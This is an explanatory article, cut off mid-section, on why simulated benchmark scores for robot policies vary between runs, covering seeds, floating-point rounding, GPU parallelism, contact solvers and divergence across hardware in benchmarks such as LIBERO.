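# Reproducibility and noise in simulated evaluation and reward for embodied AI agents

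## What does it mean for a simulated score to be reproducible?

An embodied agent is an AI system that acts through a real or simulated body, such as a robot arm, a legged robot or a vehicle. Its policy is the function, usually a neural network, that turns observations into actions. Researchers train and test these agents largely in physics simulators, programs that compute how objects move, touch and push one another. A simulated test costs little and puts no hardware at risk. It produces a score, usually the share of attempts that succeeded, which researchers use to rank policies. *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?* (Jiang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) counted 79 papers in March 2026 alone that reported results on one simulated benchmark, LIBERO.

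*Reproducibility of Machine Learning* (Albertoni, Colantonio and colleagues, 2023) recommends the term "reproducibility" for cases where an independent researcher gets the same or reasonably similar results with the original authors' data and setup. It uses "repeatability" for researchers who repeat their own experiment, and "replicability" for consistent conclusions from new data or a different setup. A laboratory that downloads another group's policy and reruns the benchmark is therefore attempting a reproduction. How close the second score must be to the first is harder to settle than for most software, because two runs with the same policy and settings can end differently. For a robot in a simulator, what counts as "reasonably similar" depends on what happens inside the test.

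### One episode of a bowl task

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) built LIBERO, a set of 130 simulated tasks for a robot arm, to study how robots carry knowledge from one task to the next. In ten of the tasks, the arm has to pick the correct one of two identical bowls, which differ only in location, and put it on a plate. One attempt at a task is called an episode, or rollout.

The episode starts with a reset, which puts the robot, the bowls and the plate in their starting positions, called the initial state. The simulator then renders what the robot's cameras would see. In *eRLT* (2026), a paper on training robot policies by reinforcement learning, the policy receives two images of 256 by 256 pixels, one from a base camera and one from a wrist camera, and eight numbers that describe the state of the robot's hand. The policy uses these and the written instruction to compute an action, such as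 a small movement of the hand and a command to close the gripper.

The *Simulation* chapter of the manual for MuJoCo, a physics engine widely used in robotics, divides a simulation step into two parts. The engine first computes accelerations from the current positions, velocities and controls. This requires finding which bodies are touching and using the contact solver to compute the forces between them. The engine then advances time by a small fixed interval *h*. In the simplest scheme, it adds *h* times the acceleration to each velocity and *h* times the velocity to each position. Simulators commonly run several such steps for every action of the policy.

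After each action, a script checks the new state against the goal. LIBERO writes goals as predicates, statements about the scene that are either true or false, such as On(bowl, plate). The episode ends in success if every predicate in the goal is true, or in failure if time runs out first. Otherwise, the simulator renders a new image and the policy computes the next action.

Engineers call this arrangement closed loop because each action depends on the results of earlier actions. In an open-loop run, the simulator replays a recorded list of actions regardless of what happens to the bowl. If the bowl sits slightly further left in the second run, an open-loop arm makes the same movements, but a closed-loop policy receives a slightly different image and may act differently. Jiang and colleagues therefore argue that replaying an action log is not enough to establish whether a benchmark is reproducible.

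### Seeds, success rates and rewards

Random numbers enter the loop at several points. Software draws them from pseudo-random generators, algorithms that start from a number called the seed and produce a sequence that looks random but is always the same for the same seed. Gymnasium's *Env* page documents a common programming interface for simulated tasks, in which a seed passed to the reset function starts the environment's own generator. The page advises users to pass the seed once, right after they create the environment, and never again. Later resets continue the same sequence, so the position of the bowl in the seventh episode depends on how many random numbers the first six episodes used.

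A seed repeats only the random draws from generators it initializes. Gymnasium seeds the random sampling of actions separately. In *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026), a comparison of open robot policies, one run seed initializes the generators for resets and task order, and the policy's own generator if the policy samples its actions. A separate training seed controls randomness during learning, such as the network's initial weights. Benchmarks sometimes leave a generator outside the seed's control. In *Faster and Better?*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that the same episode seed in RoboTwin, a benchmark for two-armed robots, can produce the same scene with a different written instruction, because the seed does not control the choice of wording.

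An episode's score *Y* is 1 if it passes the scripted check and 0 otherwise. The success rate over *N* episodes is the average score, (*Y*₁ + … + *Y*ₙ)/*N*. LIBERO supplies 50 initial states for each task, and each suite has ten tasks, so a suite score is usually an average over 500 episodes. *eRLT* describes using 50 benchmark initial states per task, whereas *Discover, Learn, and Reinforce* (2025), a paper on generating training data for robot policies, describes 50 rollouts with different random seeds. The same policy can have different success rates on a fixed list of starting positions and on a fresh draw of them, even if nothing else in the simulator varies.

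The check that scores a finished policy can also train one. In reinforcement learning a policy improves by trial and error towards a higher total of rewards, numbers that the environment returns after each step. Liu and colleagues define the objective for a LIBERO task as the expected sum of the goal predicate over the episode:

*J*(π) = E[ *g*(*s*₁) + *g*(*s*₂) + … + *g*(*s*_H) ]

Here π is the policy, *s*ₜ the state at step *t*, *H* the time limit, and *g* is 1 when the goal holds and 0 otherwise. The simulation stops as soon as the goal holds, so the sum is either 1 or 0, and its expected value is the probability of success. *eRLT* uses the same kind of predicate to define a training reward of −1 for every step without success and 0 for the step on which the policy succeeds. A policy that places the bowl at step 88 collects −87, and one that needs 102 steps collects −101. Both count as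 one success in the evaluation, so two runs with the same evaluation score can have different training rewards.

### Four targets for a second run

Jiang and colleagues distinguish four things that a second run might have to match, from the strictest to the loosest:

1. Bitwise determinism: every simulator state, image, action, reward and success label has identical bits at every step.
2. Per-episode outcome agreement: the same episodes succeed and the same episodes fail, although hidden states or pixels may differ.
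3. Aggregate-score agreement: the final success rate is the same, possibly with different episodes behind it.
4. Protocol and statistical reproducibility: the second run follows the documented procedure, records the outcome of each episode where possible, and gives a total compatible with the uncertainty that any finite number of episodes leaves.

Five invented episodes of the bowl task show how much these can differ. Run A is the original, and the other three runs are attempts to reproduce it. The last row is the sum of the rewards, calculated as in *eRLT*, without discounting and with a limit of 240 steps.

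| Episode | Run A | Run B | Run C | Run D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | success at step 88 | success at step 88 | success at step 90 | success at step 88 |
| 2 | success at step 102 | success at step 104 | failure | success at step 102 |
| 3 | failure | failure | success at step 131 | success at step 140 |
| 4 | success at step 95 | success at step 95 | success at step 97 | success at step 95 |
| 5 | failure | failure | failure | failure |
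| Success rate | 60% | 60% | 60% | 80% |
| Sum of rewards | −762 | −764 | −795 | −661 |

Run B has the same outcome as run A in every episode, but the two extra steps in episode 2 mean that the runs are not bitwise identical. Run C has the same success rate as run A, but the outcomes of episodes 2 and 3 are swapped. An engineer who wants to know why the arm dropped the bowl in episode 3 of run A can't find out from run C, where the arm did not drop it. Run D's score differs from the original by 20 percentage points, but with only five episodes that is a difference of one episode, which is too little evidence to conclude that the reproduction failed.

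Two runs can have the same number of successes but succeed on different episodes. If two runs of *S* episodes end with *a* and *b* successes, they can differ on as many episodes as the smaller of *a* + *b* and 2*S* − *a* − *b*. Jiang and colleagues use this formula to compare two policies, but it also applies to two runs of one policy. On a LIBERO task with 50 episodes, two runs that both score 90% can differ on as many as ten episodes.

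Bitwise determinism guarantees that each episode has the same outcome, and therefore that the total scores are equal. But equal totals do not guarantee that the protocol was followed. A laboratory that shortens the time limit by mistake and still scores 60% has matched the original score by luck. For this reason, Jiang and colleagues ask for more documentation when they relax the requirement for bitwise agreement. Their list of what authors should release includes the commands, seeds, initial states, details of the processor and graphics driver, and the outcome of every episode.

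### Noise and bias

A score that fails to repeat has a different fault from a score that repeats but is wrong. Suppose someone wants to know how often a policy really puts the bowl on the plate as instructed. The error of a measured score splits into two parts:

score − true value = (score − expected score) + (expected score − true value)

The first bracket is noise, the scatter of individual results around their average, and the second is bias. The squared error, averaged over many runs, equals the variance of the score plus the square of the bias. Running more episodes reduces the variance but does not change the bias.

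A simulator that repeats an episode exactly also repeats any error in its success check, so a reproducible score can still be biased. In one RoboTwin task, the instruction tells the robot to place a shoe on a mat, but the success-check script also requires the toe to point in a particular direction, which the instruction never mentions. Chen and colleagues show a rollout that fails for this reason alone, which lowers the score. In another task, a policy knocks a bottle off the table without grasping it, and the bottle rolls into the target region. The script counts this as a success, which raises the score.

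What counts as noise also depends on what the experimenter holds fixed. If a policy places the bowl in 31 of 50 fixed initial states on a machine where every run is bitwise identical, the scatter between runs is zero. But if the question is how well the policy does over all the bowl positions the task allows, those 50 positions are only one sample, and another 50 might have given 35 successes. Rerunning the same 50 on that machine cannot reveal this variation, and an observer who sees 62% every time may well trust the figure more than 50 episodes justify.

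### Intended randomness and numerical non-determinism

Much of the variation in a simulated test is deliberate. Designers randomize the positions of objects so that a policy cannot succeed by memorizing one movement. Many also vary lighting, textures, friction or mass from episode to episode, a practice called domain randomization, in the hope that a policy trained on many versions of a scene will cope with the real one. The policy itself may also be random. The original LIBERO policies output a probability distribution over movements and sample from it. Newer policies often use flow matching, which *π_RL* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes for the π series of robot models. The policy draws a vector of Gaussian noise and refines it over a fixed number of steps into a sequence of actions. The same image can therefore lead to different actions, such as grasping the bowl on one side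 or the other.

All of this intended randomness comes from pseudo-random generators, so seeding them can repeat it. It is also part of what the evaluation measures, because someone chose the distributions, and the expected success rate is an average over the bowl positions and action samples drawn from them.

Numerical non-determinism instead arises because computers round the results of arithmetic, so adding the same terms in a different order can give a slightly different sum. The *Reproducibility* page for TorchSim, a program for simulating molecules, lists two separate reasons why trajectories fail to repeat. Graphics processors may execute sums in varying order, and some integrators deliberately add random forces. The seed controls the random forces but not the order of the additions. Robot simulation has the same problem. According to Gymnasium, MuJoCo's exact behaviour shifts slightly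 between versions because of the order of floating-point operations, so exact reproducibility requires fixing the simulator version as well as the seed.

Rounding differences are measurement noise, because nobody chose a distribution for them or wants to know a policy's success rate averaged over summation orders. The random bowl positions are part of what the evaluation measures. Both kinds of variation look the same in a table of successes and failures.

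### Exact repetition or statistical agreement

There are two views on what to do about this. The first is that engineers should make simulated tests exactly repeatable wherever they can. The physics engine often allows this. According to MuJoCo's documentation, its simulations are deterministic, and two copies produce identical output if they have the same full set of inputs, including the solver's starting guess as well as positions, velocities and controls. If the rest of the system is also deterministic, every difference between two runs has a cause that engineers can trace. Chen and colleagues add that isolating the effect of a change to a policy requires holding everything else fixed. Their audit found benchmarks in which matching seeds, and even saved states, did not achieve this.

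Jiang and colleagues argue that the right standard for reproduction across different machines is statistical agreement under the same protocol. They consider bitwise determinism a useful diagnostic, but object to requiring it when a result is reproduced on other hardware. In their view, matching a published success rate exactly does not show that the policy is better than its rivals, and a small mismatch does not refute the published result if the rerun followed the protocol and chance could explain the gap. TorchSim makes a similar argument about molecular simulation, that for many purposes the statistics of many trajectories matter more than matching any single trajectory step by step.

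The two positions disagree about what a mismatch proves. When runs are expected to repeat exactly, a single differing bit is evidence that something in the setup has changed. If only statistical agreement is required, a drop of one percentage point may be noise, so a wrong library version that really lowers the policy's score by one point can go unnoticed. However, exact repetition proves only that the same computation ran twice. The choice between them depends on how often a rounding difference changes an episode from success to failure, and on how much speed and convenience are lost by requiring exact repeats.

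## Why can two runs with the same seed differ?

A seed fixes the random numbers in a run but not the order of its arithmetic, which can change the result because computers round. Simulators store positions, velocities and forces as floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits. The 32-bit format has 24 binary digits, or about seven decimal ones. Near 100,000,000, the numbers it can represent are 8 apart, so 100,000,000 + 1 rounds back to 100,000,000. The answer to a short sum then depends on where the brackets stand:

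(100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 = 0

(100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 1

Floating-point addition is not associative, so the result can depend on how the terms are grouped. NVIDIA gives this as a reason why bitwise determinism is hard to achieve in parallel programs.

The discrepancies in a robot simulation are usually far smaller than in this example. For a coordinate between one and two metres, neighbouring 32-bit numbers are about 0.12 micrometres apart. In the 64-bit format, which has 53 binary digits, both lines above give 1, and neighbouring numbers in the same range are more than 500 million times closer together. Higher precision reduces rounding error but does not eliminate it. Even in 64 bits, 10,000,000,000,000,000 + 1 gives 10,000,000,000,000,000. A difference in the last digit can matter because contact between bodies tends to amplify it.

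A program that performs the same operations in the same order makes the same rounding errors every time. Rounding can therefore make two runs differ only if something else changes the operations or their order.

### Parallel sums and atomic operations

A graphics processor, or GPU, runs thousands of threads (small streams of instructions) at the same time. To add up a long list, each thread can sum a portion of it, and the program then combines the partial sums, an operation called a reduction. If the list contains 100,000,000 and seven ones, a program that adds the ones to the large number one at a time gets 100,000,000, because each addition rounds back to that number. A program that sums the ones first gets 7, then adds it to the large number and gets 100,000,008, the nearest number it can store. If the program fixes how it divides the list and combines the portions, it gets the same answer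 in every run on that machine. A GPU with a different number of processing units may divide the list differently and get another answer.

Atomic operations can change the result between runs on the same machine. In an atomic addition, each thread adds its term directly to a shared total. The hardware finishes one addition before it starts the next, so no term gets lost, but it does not fix which thread goes first. Three threads that add the forces from three contacts on a bowl may do so in a different order on each run, even with the same seed, program and GPU. The MuJoCo documentation attributes differences between repeated runs of MuJoCo Warp, Google DeepMind and NVIDIA's version of the MuJoCo physics engine for NVIDIA GPUs, to atomic operations.

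Atomic operations can also change the order of a list, even when no rounding is involved. Collision-detection code often uses a shared counter to assign each new contact a position in a list. The final count is exact, but the contact between the bowl and the left finger may be first in one run and second in the next. *Collisions*, a page in the documentation for Newton, another GPU physics engine, explains that the order of contacts can vary between runs because thread scheduling varies.

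Changing the simulation while it runs can also change the order of operations. Isaac Lab, NVIDIA's framework for robot learning, runs on the simulator Isaac Sim, which uses the physics engine PhysX. According to Isaac Lab's *Reproducibility and Determinism*, an update to a simulation parameter can arrive while the GPU is busy with other work, which may alter the order of later operations. The page's example is domain randomization of objects' friction and other surface properties during a run. The trajectories can diverge even if the new friction values come from a correctly seeded generator.

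### Contact order and the solver's starting guess

The order of contacts matters because many contact solvers are iterative. They start from a guess at the forces and improve it in repeated passes. A Gauss–Seidel solver, one common type, corrects one force at a time and uses each corrected value in the next correction. For example, suppose two forces *x* and *y* must satisfy 2*x* + *y* = 3 and *x* + 2*y* = 3. The exact solution is *x* = *y* = 1.

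| Starting guess | Force corrected first | After one pass (*x*, *y*) | After two passes (*x*, *y*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | *x* | 1.5, 0.75 | 1.125, 0.9375 |
| 0, 0 | *y* | 0.75, 1.5 | 0.9375, 1.125 |
| 0.9, 0.9 | *x* | 1.05, 0.975 | 1.0125, 0.99375 |

All three rows approach the same solution, but a simulator stops after a set number of passes or when the remaining error falls below a tolerance. After ten passes, the values of *x* in the first two rows still differ by about three millionths. That is more than 20 times the spacing of 32-bit numbers just above 1, so if the solver stops early, a change of order can cause a difference larger than a rounding error. MuJoCo's *Computation* chapter reports that for typical robot models, ten passes of this type of solver give a result practically indistinguishable from the exact optimum. That may be accurate enough for physics, but bitwise determinism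 requires every digit to match between runs.

In the third row, the solver starts from a better guess. Simulators usually reuse the solution from the previous time step, which is called a warm start. Because MuJoCo's contact problem has a single optimum, the starting guess has no perceptible effect if the solver converges. According to MuJoCo's documentation, the effect becomes significant when users cap the iterations or loosen the tolerance, as some do in MJX, a version of the engine written in the JAX framework. MuJoCo's default solver, a Newton method, usually converges in two or three iterations, so the effect there is tiny but not zero.

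Warm starts matter most when users save a simulation mid-episode and resume it later. If the saved file holds only positions and velocities, the solver starts from a different guess after loading, and the resumed run can drift from the original. In MuJoCo, users can avoid this by also saving the previous step's accelerations.

PhysX does not offer the same remedy. According to NVIDIA's *PhysX Limitations*, the engine keeps internal contact information for several steps and cannot write it to the saved scene. A run that resumes while bodies are touching may therefore differ from the original, and NVIDIA advises users to restart from the beginning. Moving every object back to its starting position may not be enough either, because the engine recycles internal data structures, which can change the order in which it processes interactions. This explanation comes from a reply on behalf of the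 PhysX developers in the NVIDIA developer forum thread *Sims are no longer deterministic when multi-threading is enabled and rigidbodies overlap*, which recommends destroying the whole scene and rebuilding it. An episode that repeats exactly in a fresh process may therefore differ when it runs after other episodes in a long evaluation.

Objects that never touch the robot can also affect a run. PhysX divides a scene into islands, which are groups of bodies that interact through contacts or joints. According to NVIDIA, the engine may merge small independent islands to save time, particularly on a GPU. The solver may then process the bowl's contacts together with those of an unrelated object across the room. PhysX has an "enhanced determinism" setting for users who need a set of bodies to move identically whether they simulate it alone or as part of a larger scene.

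### Another machine or another version

The same source code can run as different arithmetic on another computer. Many processors can multiply two numbers, add a third, and round only once, after the addition, but compilers differ in when they use this instruction. With three significant decimal digits, 1.01 × 1.01 − 1.02 equals 0 if the processor first rounds the product, 1.0201, to 1.02, but 0.0001 if it rounds only at the end. Processors also add several numbers at once, and one that adds eight at a time forms different partial sums from one that adds four.

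Functions such as sine and cosine are another source of differences. The IEEE 754 standard determines the exact result of addition, subtraction, multiplication, division and square roots, but software libraries may return sines and cosines that differ in the last digit. A simulator needs these functions to calculate where a robot's rotating joints have moved its hand. Unity, which makes a widely used game engine, says users can make 2D physics repeat on one machine but not across different machines, because compilers and processors differ. UNIGINE, which makes another 3D engine, warns of differences between AMD and Intel hardware even in its deterministic mode.

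A software update can change the operations that the same machine performs. This is why MuJoCo's results shift slightly between releases, for example after its developers optimize code. The version in a benchmark's name does not identify the MuJoCo release a laboratory used. According to Gymnasium's *MuJoCo* page, environments labelled v5, such as the four-legged robot Ant-v5, work with MuJoCo 2.3.3 or any later release. Two laboratories can therefore report scores on Ant-v5 after using different physics code.

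Moving from MuJoCo to MuJoCo Warp changes the simulation's precision and algorithms as well as the order of operations. MuJoCo uses 64-bit numbers by default and MuJoCo Warp uses 32-bit ones. According to the documentation, collision detection, solver settings and small friction values may be sensitive to the difference. MuJoCo starts its solver from the better of two candidate guesses, whereas MuJoCo Warp always starts from the previous step's accelerations. For two boxes in contact, MuJoCo Warp generates at most four contact points by default. Its optional box collider, based on MuJoCo's code, generates up to eight, which its developers say may make stacking more stable. If an agent is trained on one engine and tested on the other, a change in its score may therefore reflect a change in the physics.

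### Rendered images and the policy's own arithmetic

Two simulators can hold identical physical states and still give a camera-based policy different images. MuJoCo's standard renderer uses OpenGL, a programming interface for graphics, and Gymnasium lists three ways to run it: GLFW, which uses the GPU and opens a window; EGL, which uses the GPU without a window; and OSMesa, which uses the CPU. The OpenGL standard does not require different implementations to produce identical pixels, so a new driver or a switch from EGL to OSMesa can alter an image slightly. MuJoCo Warp has a separate renderer that its developers optimized for speed at low fidelity. Because it leaves out effects such as light reflected between surfaces, its images can differ by much more than a rounding error.

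The policy then processes the image with a neural network, which consists mostly of matrix multiplications in which every output is a long sum. Software libraries contain several GPU programs, known as kernels, for the same multiplication, and these divide the sum differently. The choice of kernel can depend on the GPU model, the library version and the matrix sizes. Some libraries time several kernels when the program starts and keep the fastest, so the choice can change between two launches on the same machine.

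Large robot policies share much of their design with language models, whose developers have studied this problem closely. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* notes that language-model output varies even when users run the model on their own hardware. It describes a common hypothesis that the variation comes from rounding combined with threads that finish in varying order. A change in batch size can also alter the output, without any race between threads. An evaluation of 50 parallel episodes may send all 50 observations through the network as one batch. As episodes end, the batch shrinks, and the library may switch to another kernel. The action in one episode can then depend on how many other episodes are still running.

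Batch sizes repeat if everything else does, unless a server groups requests by when they arrive. *Full Determinism for Reproducible RL Training*, from the documentation of verl, a library for training language models, describes several settings that address this problem. One makes each request's output independent of the rest of the batch, and another gives every request a fixed priority, so that arrival times no longer determine the order. The library also restarts the random generator for each request, which matters for a flow-matching robot policy. If all episodes draw their starting noise from one generator, two requests that swap places also swap their noise, and the actions can change.

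It can be hard to tell whether differences between runs come from the network's arithmetic or the simulator's. DDPG7, in *"rewords" are different under the same conditions*, describes training a policy eight times in Isaac Gym, an earlier NVIDIA simulator, always with seed 42. One reward curve differed from the rest. When DDPG7 changed the network's activation function, which transforms the output of each layer, the curve was different every time. Someone replying on behalf of the developers named changes to the environment during the run and non-deterministic operations in the network as likely causes. The greater variation after the network was changed suggests that the network was the source, but doesn't prove it, because a different network also moves the robot differently and so changes the contacts in the simulation.

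### Clocks and separate processes

Some simulators tie the physics to real time. *Deterministic Mode*, from the documentation for the BeamNG driving simulator, explains that video games advance the simulation by the time between two rendered frames. A busy computer renders fewer frames, so each simulation step is longer.

Changing the length of the time step can cause much larger errors than rounding does. Suppose a bowl falls from rest for one thirtieth of a second, and the simulator updates the velocity first and then uses the new velocity to update the position. The bowl falls 10.9 millimetres with one long step and 8.2 millimetres with two steps of half the length. That 2.7-millimetre difference is more than 20,000 times the spacing of 32-bit coordinates between one and two metres. BeamNG's deterministic mode removes this cause by keeping the step rate constant, though its developers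 say other sources of non-determinism remain.

A similar problem arises when the simulator and the policy run as separate processes and the simulator does not wait. With physics steps of 5 milliseconds, an action that arrives 12 milliseconds after the observation takes effect at the third step, and one that arrives after 18 milliseconds takes effect at the fourth. The delay depends on what else the computer is doing. If the simulator pauses until the action arrives, the delay no longer affects the result, but the test then leaves out the time the policy takes to compute an action, which a real robot cannot avoid.

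The table lists each source of differences between runs, with the comparison in which it appears. A source that makes repeated runs differ on one machine can also make runs differ between machines.

| Source | Where it acts | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic additions on a GPU | repeats on one machine | deterministic kernels, or physics on the main processor |
| Reductions that divide a sum differently | machines and versions | same GPU model and library version |
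| Order of contacts | repeats on one machine | sort the contacts; create objects in the same order |
| Warm starts after loading a saved state | repeats on one machine | save the solver's starting guess |
| Contact information that PhysX retains | repeats on one machine | rebuild the scene and start from the beginning |
| Parameter changes during a GPU run | repeats on one machine | set parameters before the first step |
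| Compiler, processor and maths library | machines | same hardware and compiled program, or portable maths functions |
| Simulator release | versions | install the exact same release |
| Rendering method and graphics driver | machines and versions | fix and record both |
| Kernel choice and batch size in the policy | repeats on one machine | fixed kernels, batch-invariant inference |
| Action noise from a shared generator | repeats on one machine, if request order varies | separate seed for each request |
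| Real-time clocks and separate processes | repeats on one machine | fixed time step; the simulator waits for the policy |

### What the engines guarantee

No engine's guarantee covers this whole table. Isaac Lab's applies only on the same hardware and version of Isaac Sim, and only to scenes made of rigid bodies and articulations (rigid parts connected by joints). It covers a robot arm moving a bowl but not one folding a towel, because PhysX makes no such guarantee for cloth or soft bodies. The program that uses PhysX must also be deterministic, with fixed time steps and the same objects created in the same order. The forum reply adds that the number of processor threads should make no difference. However, it was a response to a user who had reported that it did, and the respondent conceded that the user might have found an untested case.

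MuJoCo's guarantee of identical results covers a single version, and only if the user restores the complete state. An older edition of its manual made one exception, for simulated sensor noise that came from C's built-in random number generator. MuJoCo Warp is not deterministic on a GPU, so users who need identical results have to run it on the CPU. Its developers are tracking work on a deterministic GPU mode.

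The Newton physics engine has an option, off by default, that makes the order of contacts on a GPU reproducible. When a collision produces more contacts than the solver needs, Newton keeps a representative few. With the option on, it breaks ties between equally good candidates using a number derived from the geometry, such as the index of a triangle, then sorts the remaining contacts by the pair of shapes they belong to. The option does not yet cover hydroelastic contacts, in which Newton computes forces over an area instead of at points. It also does not guarantee a repeatable simulation, because Newton can pass its contacts to MuJoCo Warp, whose results on a GPU may vary even if the contacts arrive in the same order.

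Rapier, a physics engine written in the Rust programming language, offers the strongest guarantee of repeatability. By default, it gives identical results on one machine when the engine and compiler versions stay the same. According to Rapier's *Determinism* page, an optional feature extends this to computers with different processors and operating systems, provided that the processors comply with the 2008 edition of IEEE 754. The program must also add objects in the same order and use a particular library for any sines or cosines in its starting values. Users can test this by saving the state of the simulated world on two machines after the same number of steps and comparing hashes, which are short codes computed from every byte of a file. According to the documentation, the hashes will match exactly.

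Rapier's parallel solver gives the same results as its sequential one, whatever the number of threads. Parallel execution therefore need not cause non-determinism, as long as the developers control the order of the arithmetic. But Rapier's guarantee, like the others, covers only the physics, so a camera-based policy that runs on two machines with matching physics can still receive different pixels.

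Making a physics engine repeat a run exactly slows it down, limits its features, or both. In 2017, Blue_man, a user of the Unreal game engine, quoted PhysX's description of its enhanced setting as improving determinism "at the expense of performance". Newton's developers say their option adds a small overhead, consisting of some extra storage for each contact and one sort per frame. Rapier's cross-platform determinism feature cannot be combined with its option to process eight numbers at once.

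Users of MuJoCo Warp lose more by moving the physics to the main processor, because MuJoCo Warp is designed to simulate many copies of a scene at once on a GPU. If the policy still learns on the GPU, copying data back and forth can become the bottleneck. In Isaac Lab, repeatable runs require giving up changes to friction during an episode, and rebuilding a PhysX scene for every episode takes longer than a simple reset. Making the policy's computation repeatable can also mean giving up speed. For bitwise repeatable training, the *Reproducibility* page of vime, a language-model training library, instructs users to uninstall FlashAttention 3, a library that speeds up a central operation in these models.

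## How does a rounding error change the outcome of an episode, and how often?

A difference of a tenth of a micrometre doesn't normally change whether a bowl ends up on a plate unless it grows at least ten-thousandfold before the episode ends. Whether it grows that much depends on how the objects move and touch, and on how the policy reacts to its camera images.

### Exponential growth

Imagine two runs that are identical except that the bowl starts a distance *d*(0) further to the left in one of them. In many mechanical systems, a small difference of this kind grows in proportion to its current size, which gives

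*d*(*t*) = *d*(0) · exp(λ*t*)

Here *t* counts time steps and λ, the Lyapunov exponent, is the growth rate per step. If λ is positive and the motion stays within bounds, the system is chaotic. The difference doubles every (ln 2)/λ steps, or about every ten steps when λ is 0.069.

At that rate, a difference of 10⁻⁷ metres, roughly the spacing of 32-bit numbers between one and two metres, reaches 1 millimetre after about 133 steps. With 64-bit numbers, the initial difference might be 10⁻¹⁶ metres, which reaches 1 millimetre after about 432 steps. Each extra decimal digit of precision therefore delays the divergence by only 33 steps. That delay can still be enough for a short episode, since the 64-bit difference is below 2 nanometres after 240 steps. In an episode of 1,000 steps, the difference becomes visible well before the end.

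The formula applies only while the difference between the two runs is small. If a bowl stays on the table in both runs, its two positions cannot be further apart than the size of the table, so the difference stops growing at a limit that depends on the scene, not on the original error. The growth rate is also an average, and in a robot task the difference may hardly change while the arm moves through empty space, then grow abruptly when objects make contact.

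### What contact adds

A ball bouncing off a round post shows how contact enlarges an error. If the ball arrives slightly further to the left, it hits a part of the post that faces a slightly different way, so it leaves in a slightly different direction. Suppose the radii of the ball and the post add up to 2 centimetres, the hit is almost head-on, and the ball loses no speed. After the ball travels another 20 centimetres, the sideways difference is 21 times as large as it was before the bounce. Four such bounces enlarge a difference of 10⁻⁷ metres to about 2 centimetres, even if they take only a few time steps.

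Contact can also make a small difference between runs grow suddenly. A gripper finger may come down just outside the rim of a bowl in one run, allowing a grasp, but land on the rim and tip the bowl in another, even if the finger positions differed by less than a micrometre.

Friction causes a similar jump between sticking and slipping. Suppose friction can hold a resting cube against a push of up to 0.35 times its weight, but resists a sliding cube with only 0.25 times its weight. A steady push just below the limit leaves the cube where it is, but a push just above it, which may differ only in the last digit, accelerates the cube at 0.98 metres per second squared and moves it 4.9 millimetres in a tenth of a second. Simulators that use the same friction coefficient for resting and sliding objects avoid the sudden drop in resistance, but a small difference in the push can still decide whether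 the cube starts to slide.

### When friction and feedback shrink the difference

Some contacts reduce errors or stop them from growing. If a bowl slides to a stop in both runs, friction removes any difference in speed, and the remaining difference in position stops growing. A marble in a round dish comes to rest near the bottom wherever it starts. When a parallel gripper closes on an off-centre block, one finger pushes the block until both fingers touch it, which largely removes the initial offset in the closing direction.

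A policy can have the same effect by correcting its errors. If it removes a tenth of the remaining distance to its target at every step, the difference between two runs also shrinks by a tenth per step, so λ in the formula is negative. After 100 steps, a 1-millimetre difference is below 30 nanometres.

But feedback can also make two runs diverge. A policy that could grasp a bowl on either side may go left after one image and right after another that is almost the same. The robot's hand in one run then moves away from its position in the other at full speed, and the difference grows far faster than it would from the physics alone.

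### The same episode on different computers

Jiang and colleagues traced this process in pairs of closed-loop episodes. In one comparison, on task 8 of the LIBERO-Goal suite, they changed only the CPU and kept the policy, seed, initial state, code and GPU model the same. The simulator states differed after the first step (step 0). The camera images first differed at step 54, the actions at step 58, and the reward and the signal that ends the episode at step 88.

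The long delay before the images changed is plausible because a digital image usually stores each colour of a pixel as one of 256 levels, and moving a bowl by less than a micrometre will rarely change any pixel's stored levels. The four-step delay between the images changing and the actions changing would make sense if the policy computed several actions from one image before using the next, as many large robot policies do. Jiang and colleagues also recorded contacts and found that the difference between the two runs grew around contacts involving the bowl. While the arm was grasping and lifting the bowl, the type of contact between the bowl and the table differed between the runs.

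They made similar comparisons on four benchmarks, each paired with one policy: LIBERO; CALVIN, in which a robot carries out chains of five instructions; SimplerEnv, which recreates real robot setups in simulation; and RoboCasa, a set of kitchen tasks. For the CPU comparison, they used AMD and Intel machines with the same GPU model, an RTX A6000. For the GPU comparison, they kept the AMD processor model and replaced the RTX A6000 with an RTX 6000 Ada.

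| Benchmark and policy | Different CPU, same GPU model | Same CPU model, different GPU |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO, OpenVLA-OFT | states diverged in 10 of 10 tasks; images and actions in 5 of 10 | actions diverged at step 10, followed by states, images and reward |
| CALVIN, GR-1 | 0 of 50 pairs of task chains diverged | actions diverged at step 0, followed by states and images |
| SimplerEnv, CogACT | actions and states diverged at step 0, images at step 3, success at step 38 | actions and states diverged from step 0, followed by images; both runs failed |
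| RoboCasa, StarVLA | states and contacts diverged immediately, images and actions at step 4, success at step 19 | actions, contacts, states and images diverged from the first steps, success at step 18 |

What differs first between two runs suggests where the divergence began. When the GPU changed on LIBERO and CALVIN, the actions differed before the physics did, which suggests that the divergence began in the policy's neural network. When the CPU changed on LIBERO, the physics differed first. When the CPU changed on SimplerEnv, the actions differed while the images were still identical, so the divergence may have arisen in code that prepared the images for the network or turned its output into commands.

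In CALVIN, all 50 pairs of task chains matched exactly between the AMD and Intel machines, but changing the GPU altered the first action. Getting the same results after one hardware change therefore doesn't establish that a benchmark's results will stay the same after another.

As a control, Jiang and colleagues repeated runs on the same machine, and the recorded data were identical to the last bit. Ordinary run-to-run variability is therefore unlikely to explain the differences in the table. The result also shows that runs with large policies and contact-rich tasks can repeat exactly on one machine.

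The LIBERO row comes closest to measuring how often a difference matters. In five of the ten tasks, the difference never reached the images or the actions. In the other five it did, and in some of those the final outcome changed, but Jiang and colleagues do not give a rate. A difference in reward at one step does not always mean a different outcome, since both runs may still succeed. Jiang and colleagues designed these tests to show that exact agreement can fail, so the table is a poor basis for estimating how many of a benchmark's episodes would change.

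### A soft tennis racket dropped five times

Even identical inputs on the same GPU can lead to very different results if the physics solver is non-deterministic. In *PhysLDM*, Zhang, Xu and Pan (2026) trained a neural network to predict how soft objects fall and deform. Because their training data came from a GPU solver, they tested whether it always produced the same result from the same starting state.

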